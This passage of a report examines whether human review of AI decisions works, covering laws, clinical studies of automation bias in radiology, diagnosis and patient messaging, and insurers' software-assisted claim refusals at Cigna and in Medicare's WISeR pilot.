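American states have mostly regulated one sector at a time. Several restrict insurers' use of software to refuse care. A 2025 Illinois law forbids therapists to use AI-generated treatment plans unless a licensed professional has reviewed and approved them. Texas requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates. These laws are narrow, but they make clear which professional must check the AI's work.

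California has a broader rule, closer to the European approach. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more specific than Article 22, but California's privacy law exempts much of the financial and medical data that federal law already protects. Federal credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but does not require a person to review the refusal.

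In Asia, South Korea has gone furthest towards the European model. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, including systems used in healthcare, loan screening and decisions about public services. An earlier change to its privacy law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use, and has no comparable requirement for human review.

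### Can people do what these rules require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. They cannot reliably judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they follow bad advice and override good advice, problems that requiring "meaningful" involvement does not fix.

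Green also argues that the rules make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can justify software that it would not trust to run alone by pointing to the official who will catch its mistakes. If the official misses one, attention turns to that person and away from those who built or bought the software. Green would require agencies to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopts the algorithm.

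The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong if it covers every task. In the bird identification experiment described earlier, people corrected most of the AI's errors. The fake hotel reviews in the same experiment and the job applications that managers barely opened fit Green's argument much better.

The EDPS accepts much of the criticism. It warns that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect made an automated decision, and that human oversight cannot compensate for a defective system. But it thinks oversight can work under the right conditions, and it takes four of them from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Reviewers need a practical way to override the system, enough information to evaluate its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair.

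Organisations can do a lot to give reviewers the means and the freedom to override a system. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Better staffing and different instructions might have made their review more effective. The EDPS also recommends giving reviewers enough time and protecting them from punishment when they override a system.

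The second condition, information, is harder to get right. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine learning system. When the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A hospital that added such explanations to meet this condition could make its doctors more likely to follow bad advice.

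It is also difficult to ensure that reviewers have good intentions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers found that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank's reviewers may have full authority and plenty of time and still approve unfair refusals because they think the bank wants them to.

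The four conditions therefore only partly answer Green's first objection. They identify faults that organisations can correct and explain why some reviewers fail. But the EDPS presents them as necessary for effective oversight, not sufficient. An organisation could appear to meet all four and still have reviewers who miss most errors because the errors are too subtle.

They do less to answer the objection about legitimacy. The EDPS wants organisations to test systems rigorously before using them and not to rely on reviewers to make up for poor testing, which is good advice but has no legal force. Article 22, the British Act and Article 14 do not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation can meet their description of a good reviewer without showing that the reviewer catches errors. Green's proposal to require evidence first addresses this more directly, although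 its public review is designed for government agencies and would be hard to apply to a private bank.

Removing the existing rules would still be a mistake. European law distinguishes real involvement from token approval. Because of that distinction, the ICO could tell employers that a manager's glance at a red score was not enough, and the Dutch regulator could fine Uber without having to prove how many of the suspensions were wrong.

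## What do clinicians check, and how often do they catch the AI's errors?

Although the law sets no minimum catch rate, researchers have measured the rate among clinicians, and it depends heavily on what they are checking.

When AI software circles a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot and decide whether it is suspicious. Checking the unmarked areas takes more effort, because the radiologist has to search them as if there were no software.

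Judging a diagnostic suggestion is closer to repeating the whole diagnosis. Suppose a patient is short of breath and the software suggests a blood clot in the lung. To judge that suggestion, the doctor has to consider what else could cause the symptom and which tests would distinguish between the possibilities. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, suggests that this is why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with diagnoses. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it.

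Clinicians also approve text drafted by AI, such as a reply to a patient or a note of a consultation. To notice what a reply leaves out, the doctor needs to know the patient's record and have some idea of what a good reply would contain. A doctor checking a note has the advantage of having been at the consultation, but must remember what the patient said.

### Why it matters to the FDA whether a doctor can check

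In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. American law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January. Software must meet four conditions:

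- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information about the patient, or with general sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

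To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient.

Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

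Developers can sell exempt software without first showing the FDA that its advice is accurate, so the doctor's review largely replaces the regulator's. The FDA does discuss automation bias, distinguishing between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and says some developers may need to run usability tests. But it doesn't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that doctors must catch, and doctors might never read even a very good explanation of the software's advice.

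The exemption also leaves the most freedom where the evidence for AI is weakest. It may cover software that lists possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and laboratory results, although trials of that kind of help have been much less encouraging than trials of software that analyses scans. Scan-analysis software is always a device, even though large trials support some uses of it.

### MASAI: less reading and more cancers found

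The best evidence for allocating human review carefully comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Sweden.

The AI-supported method reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Because each examination normally takes two readings, this implies that roughly nine in ten had only one reader.

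Fewer readings could have meant more missed cancers, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table combines its results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, case counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and detection rates from Sánchez.

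| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found, counting interval cancers as missed. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Screening therefore found a larger share of cancers in the AI-supported group without more false alarms.

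The researchers set out to show that the interval cancer rate would be no more than 20 per cent higher with AI. It was 12 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University overstates this result by promising fewer missed cancers in its headline, although the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

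MASAI measured neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 were probably cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, and finding them early may help. Others may have been harmless, and the results so far don't show how many were of each kind.

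The MASAI trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. It compared two ways of organising screening, and the one with AI did better. A hospital would need other evidence before letting the software clear low-risk scans without a reader. It would also need other evidence if it bought different software, because MASAI tested a single system in one national programme.

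### Wrong marks and missing marks

Experiments with known errors can measure the catch rate, and the results are much worse. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct grade in 20 per cent of cases, moderately experienced readers in 25 per cent and very experienced readers in 46 per cent. When the suggestion was right, each group was about 80 per cent accurate.

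This early demonstration is a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in a clinic, because the AI was fictitious, its error rate was far higher than that of real products, and no patient was waiting for a result. The tendency also extends to human advice. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

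In a 2026 eye-tracking study included in the same review, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71 per cent when working alone but only 39 per cent with the AI. They thus seem to have missed nearly half of these cancers that they would have found without it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

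These results are compatible with MASAI. Radiologists using AI can miss more of the cancers that the AI overlooks and still find more cancers overall, if the AI marks enough of the ones they would otherwise have missed. Good overall results therefore do not show that radiologists are an effective check on the AI.

### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

The most direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. AI that marks growths on the screen raises this share considerably. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

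Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had become used to such software performed without it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those from the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so the patients might have differed between the two periods, or something else might have changed at the centres. The study also covers too short a time to show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez seems right to treat the fall as an early signal.

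Even if the loss is real, AI may still be worth using, because a centre that always uses the software could find more adenomas than before. But its doctors would do worse when the software was unavailable, and they might also be less able to spot growths that it missed.

### Doctors who follow a wrong diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice wrong diagnostic advice. Their 2025 trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

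Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations had planted errors in three of the cases. If those three cases account for the whole difference, the errors lowered scores on them by about 23 percentage points on average. Doctors given the flawed recommendations also chose the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent.

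Training evidently did not make these doctors immune, but it may have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. (A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues as another remedy.)

The trial also does not show how much of the difference was harm. Everyone in it had access to AI, so the researchers compared partly wrong advice with right advice, but never with no advice. Some of the doctors who scored lower may have only missed out on help that the others received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* provides better evidence of harm. In its simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to below the participants' baseline.

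In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each one and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw these in only some of the consultations, which allowed a comparison that Qazi and colleagues lacked. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's in 55.8 per cent of cases where they could see its suggestion and 38.8 per cent where they could not.

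A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI may not have been misled by it, because difficult cases mislead both people and software. Much of the agreement in this study would have occurred anyway. The remaining difference of 17 points might be due to automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's benefit, because the doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

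### Approving messages to patients

American doctors receive many written messages from patients, and some hospitals now use AI to draft the replies. A clinician must approve each draft before it is sent, which makes this a simple form of human-in-the-loop review.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of these flawed drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90 per cent called the drafts trustworthy, and 75 per cent thought them safe to use.

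Doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the flawed drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The share they failed to correct was higher, so they must often have edited a draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about those replies.

Every doctor in this simulation worked from AI drafts, so the results do not show how many similar errors they would have made writing replies themselves. The simulation's error rate, one flawed draft in every four or five, is also not realistic for every product, and doctors may check less carefully where errors are rarer.

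Review can fail in another way, by taking more time than the draft saves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a study from Dartmouth College, estimated this burden by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. An AI judge worked out how much of the clinician's reply the draft already contained (recall, R) and how much of the draft the clinician could keep (precision, P). The researchers combined these into one score:

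F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They interpret this score as the expected reduction in editing work. A draft identical to the clinician's reply would score 1, and a draft with nothing useful would score 0.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions got the best result, 0.26, on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages. Its drafts contained 43 per cent of what the clinicians wanted to say, but the clinicians would have kept only 20 per cent of each draft. The best methods averaged only 0.14 on 300 real patient messages, for which privacy rules limited the researchers to small models on their own server.

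When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, however, the score was just 0.24. Good clinicians answer the same message very differently, so many of the edits would reflect personal preference rather than correct errors. The method also assumes that clinicians would turn each draft into the reply they would have written alone, but they would probably accept a different but adequate answer. Accepting whatever seems adequate would save time, but it would also make clinicians more likely to let an omission through.

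The drafts often omitted questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, compared with 2 per cent for the small models without special instructions. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 per cent of replies, compared with 34 per cent for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

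This error is hard to catch because the draft answers the patient's question sensibly and nothing in it prompts the reviewer to consider pregnancy.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30 per cent of them. If they have to edit 75 per cent, he thinks starting again may be quicker. But the team has not yet timed any doctors, so the claim that editing can take longer than writing is still an estimate.

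Evidence from real use suggests that AI-drafted replies to patients save little time, if any. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large health system in New York, who used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. When they used one, they saved about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

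The system also drafted replies to the 80 per cent of messages that nobody answered. Suppose that 100 messages arrive and the drafts save staff 20 seconds on each of the 20 they answer, or 400 seconds in total. Glancing at each of the 80 unnecessary drafts for five seconds would use up the whole saving.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports a similar pattern in other hospitals' trials, where clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. Better software should help. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians thought that drafts from two models run by their own institution needed less editing than those from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software.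 Some of the clinical recommendations still worried them, and the researchers concluded that a person must review every reply.

### Is the doctor's review symbolic, or unnecessary?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, that human oversight of medical AI offers more reassurance than protection. They say that clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning the AI properly, and that a single reviewer cannot see harms to particular groups of patients. They also argue that current rules put responsibility on individual clinicians while hiding the part institutions play. They propose giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and shifting liability towards the organisations that build and use them.

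There is strong evidence that an AI tool's harms can stay hidden from the doctors who use it. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have worked out these rates from seeing one alert at a time.

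Another widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm made Black patients seem healthier than they were. Sánchez cites a simulation in which measuring illness directly raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor could have carefully reviewed every one of these patients without noticing the pattern.

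Clinicians catch some of the AI's errors in individual cases, so calling their review "symbolic" is too strong. The doctors in Biro's simulation corrected about a third of the dangerous drafts, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment corrected nearly half of the wrong grades. These rates are too low for a hospital to depend on, but they would spare some patients harm. Lack of time only partly explains the missed errors. The doctors in Qazi's study had more than 12 minutes for each case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

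*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that doctors may add little because AI alone can outperform doctors who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. A 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* goes further, arguing that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, for work such as diagnosis and managing chronic disease. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, which publishes the article on its website, invests in AI and would gain if hospitals agreed. By contrast, the American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them, according to Medical Economics.

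The best-known evidence that AI does better alone is a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

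Doctors would therefore have done better by copying GPT-4's answers. The researchers suggest that some doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. It used only six cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models might do better still.

A broader analysis, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, gives the *BMJ Digital Health & AI* argument some support. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. This complicates the advice to judge first to avoid anchoring, but it is perhaps not surprising, since being influenced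 by the AI usually helps when the AI is usually right.

However, a high score on written cases is weak evidence for removing the doctor from real ones, as the *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article acknowledges. Whoever writes a case has already chosen the facts. The woman with nausea had not said whether she might be pregnant, and the important step was to ask her. The small models in the Dartmouth study were particularly bad at asking for missing information, but instructions to consider such questions raised the share of replies that asked about symptoms from 2 to 26 per cent, so the weakness may be easier to fix than it looks.

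Researchers have tested AI on real patients without a specialist's review for at least one narrow task. In a trial that Sánchez describes, software checked 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage. It detected the damage in 87.2 per cent of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not, which met the targets set with the FDA in advance. A comparable trial for general diagnosis would have to let the AI question patients itself, and researchers would have to follow those patients long enough to find out what it had missed.

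## Who reviews when an insurer's software recommends refusing care?

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether to pay for care that another doctor has ordered. In prior authorisation, the patient's doctor asks the insurer for approval before giving the treatment. In claims review, the insurer decides after the treatment, when it receives the bill. In either case, the insurer may refuse to pay because it does not consider the care medically necessary.

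Insurers usually let software approve a request alone but require a clinician to sign a refusal. This protects patients from the more obvious harm, a wrongful refusal, which can leave them in pain or with a large bill. But like credit analysts who review only refusals, the clinicians never see the software's wrongful approvals.

### How a request reaches a clinician

Suppose a doctor in Oklahoma wants to give a 70-year-old a steroid injection for back pain. The patient has traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older Americans. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, but since January 2026 a pilot called WISeR has required it for more than a dozen kinds of treatment in six states. The doctor sends the diagnosis, the patient's notes and any scans to Humata Health, the company that reviews Oklahoma's requests.

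Humata can approve a request without a clinician if the request meets Medicare's criteria. Its chief executive told Think Global Health that the company approves 88 per cent of requests immediately. A nurse and a physician review the other 12 per cent and approve many of them.

After a refusal, the doctor can add documents and resubmit the request as often as necessary, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot. The doctor can also ask to discuss the case with a reviewer. Alternatively, the doctor can warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, give the injection anyway and appeal when Medicare rejects the claim.

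Whether a patient faces scrutiny depends heavily on choices made before any clinician opens the file. CMS chose the states and the treatments, and the company chose how its software would sort requests. CMS also plans a "gold card" that would exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the criteria. Two patients with the same back pain could be treated differently because one's doctor writes fuller notes.

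Sorting can also bypass clinicians entirely. EFF, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot and found that Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished (EFF, 2026). Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Because this plan would have produced no refusals, it satisfied the rule that a clinician must review every refusal.

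### Cigna's 300,000 refusals

In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on a claims review system at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. The system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether Cigna covers the billed test or treatment for the diagnosis listed. If not, the system sends the claim to a Cigna doctor for refusal.

According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims that its software had flagged over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 took about ten seconds.

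One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, so his doctor ordered the test, which confirmed that he was deficient. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

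Cigna says the reporting misdescribes PxDx and its use. The company describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes, with no algorithms, AI or machine learning. It uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, so a refusal denies payment rather than care. Cigna also says that its doctors review the claims whose codes do not match, and that PxDx automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks.

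That last figure does not contradict ProPublica's account. If it held in those two months, PxDx checked about 5 million claims and the 300,000 refusals were the remaining 6 per cent. Paying most claims quickly does not show how carefully doctors examined the others. Whether PxDx counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple rule's recommendations as easily as a complex model's.

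Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of their case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The 1.2-second average is one of those allegations, so the court has not found that it is accurate.

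Cigna argued that it kept its promise to have a medical director decide what was medically necessary, because its medical directors used the tool. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the health plans, saying it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He therefore allowed some plaintiffs to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law.

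Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that the system never handled their claims and they offered no evidence in reply.

Cigna still disputes the central allegation. In its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

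On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

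### Paying companies when Medicare does not pay

WISeR applies the one-sided design to public insurance, and CMS pays the companies that run it a percentage of the savings from their reviews. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, estimates that about 207,500 people in the six states used the affected services in 2024. CMS chose these services because it suspects that providers overuse them or bill for them fraudulently.

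The companies can keep up to 25 per cent of the savings, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. The article also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS has tried to weaken this incentive. It audits decisions and can expel companies that make inaccurate ones. Companies must also bear the cost of reviewing resubmitted requests, and they lose their payment for any refusal overturned on appeal. But EFF found that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. A company that keeps 20 per cent of the savings would earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure, or $180 after the largest cut, and nothing for approving it. Losing the whole payment is a much stronger deterrent, but that can happen only if someone appeals.

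The incentive applies to the company. Whether it affects the clinicians who sign refusals depends on how the company pays and manages them. The clinicians' role is also disputed. An anonymous engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions, but CMS says the companies do.

### What the approval rates can show

Early figures from three states differ widely. The Texas rates come from the Washington Post, as cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The Washington State rate comes from HEALTH CARE un-covered and covers decisions up to 30 March.

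| State | Company | Approved at first | Approved after physician review | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | 88% | – | – |
| Texas | Cohere Health | 62% | 84% | 84% |
| Washington | Virtix Health | – | – | 47% |

In Texas, 38 of every 100 requests did not get initial approval. Physicians then approved 22 of those and refused the other 16, so they were evidently not rubber-stamping refusals as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. The figures do not show whether the software had recommended refusing all 38 requests or had failed to find enough evidence to approve them. If it only passed on unclear cases, the physicians were mostly deciding cases it had left open rather than correcting its mistakes.

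The Texas figures also do not show whether the physicians were right. Some of the 22 approvals may have been for unnecessary treatment, and some of the 16 refusals may have denied patients care they needed. To measure the catch rate, independent clinicians would have to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the earlier decisions. CMS's audits could provide some of this evidence, since they compare the companies' decisions with Medicare's criteria.

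Washington's 47 per cent is more worrying but even harder to interpret. It could reflect careless refusals, incomplete paperwork or many unjustified requests. The figure does not separate the software's recommendations from the clinicians' decisions, so it cannot be used to work out how often the clinicians disagreed with the software. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

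WISeR targets services with a history of misuse, so even reviewers who made no mistakes might approve a smaller share of requests than insurers do in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Those insurers approve more than 90 per cent of requests, and critics often compare WISeR's rates with theirs.

Approval rates also leave out patients who are still waiting. In February, CMS told New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. In an April survey, Washington hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The rule that a clinician must review refusals does not help these patients, because their requests have not been refused.

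Some doctors may stop requesting approval, which leaves reviewers with nothing to assess. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared changes in the six WISeR states with changes elsewhere. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the other states, and other WISeR services fell by 19.5 per cent. Neprash says they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also does not separate refusals from requests that doctors never made.

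In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that WISeR was legally a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The decision concerned procedure, not the quality of the reviews. It let opponents force a Senate vote on repeal, which they lost 46 to 50 in July. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In November 2026 WISeR was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December, and CMS planned to add services, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

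### Does it help to require a doctor?

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified health professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal on those grounds individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

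The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, adopted a similar position in June 2026. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth in policies* reports that the AMA opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of physician review and wants insurers to disclose how their tools work and whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision. The policy commits the AMA to lobbying for such rules but does not bind insurers. The state laws generally do not apply to traditional Medicare or to plans that employers fund themselves.

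None of these measures sets a minimum time per case. Even before SB 1120, California required a licensed professional to make refusals on medical grounds, and doctors signed Cigna's refusals. A law that requires only a doctor's decision could therefore leave a system like the one ProPublica described almost unchanged.

Requiring a doctor's decision still gives patients something to enforce. The Cigna plaintiffs can pursue their case partly because their plans required a medical director to decide. The newer laws should make such cases easier because they specify what the doctor must do. Signing 50 refusals at once is hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement for individual review, and no doctor can meet a requirement to consider a patient's clinical history in 1.2 seconds. Both laws therefore indirectly limit how quickly doctors can refuse care.

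The time spent on review also makes refusals expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which it estimated would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, so Cigna would have lost money by refusing these claims if each had needed an ordinary review.

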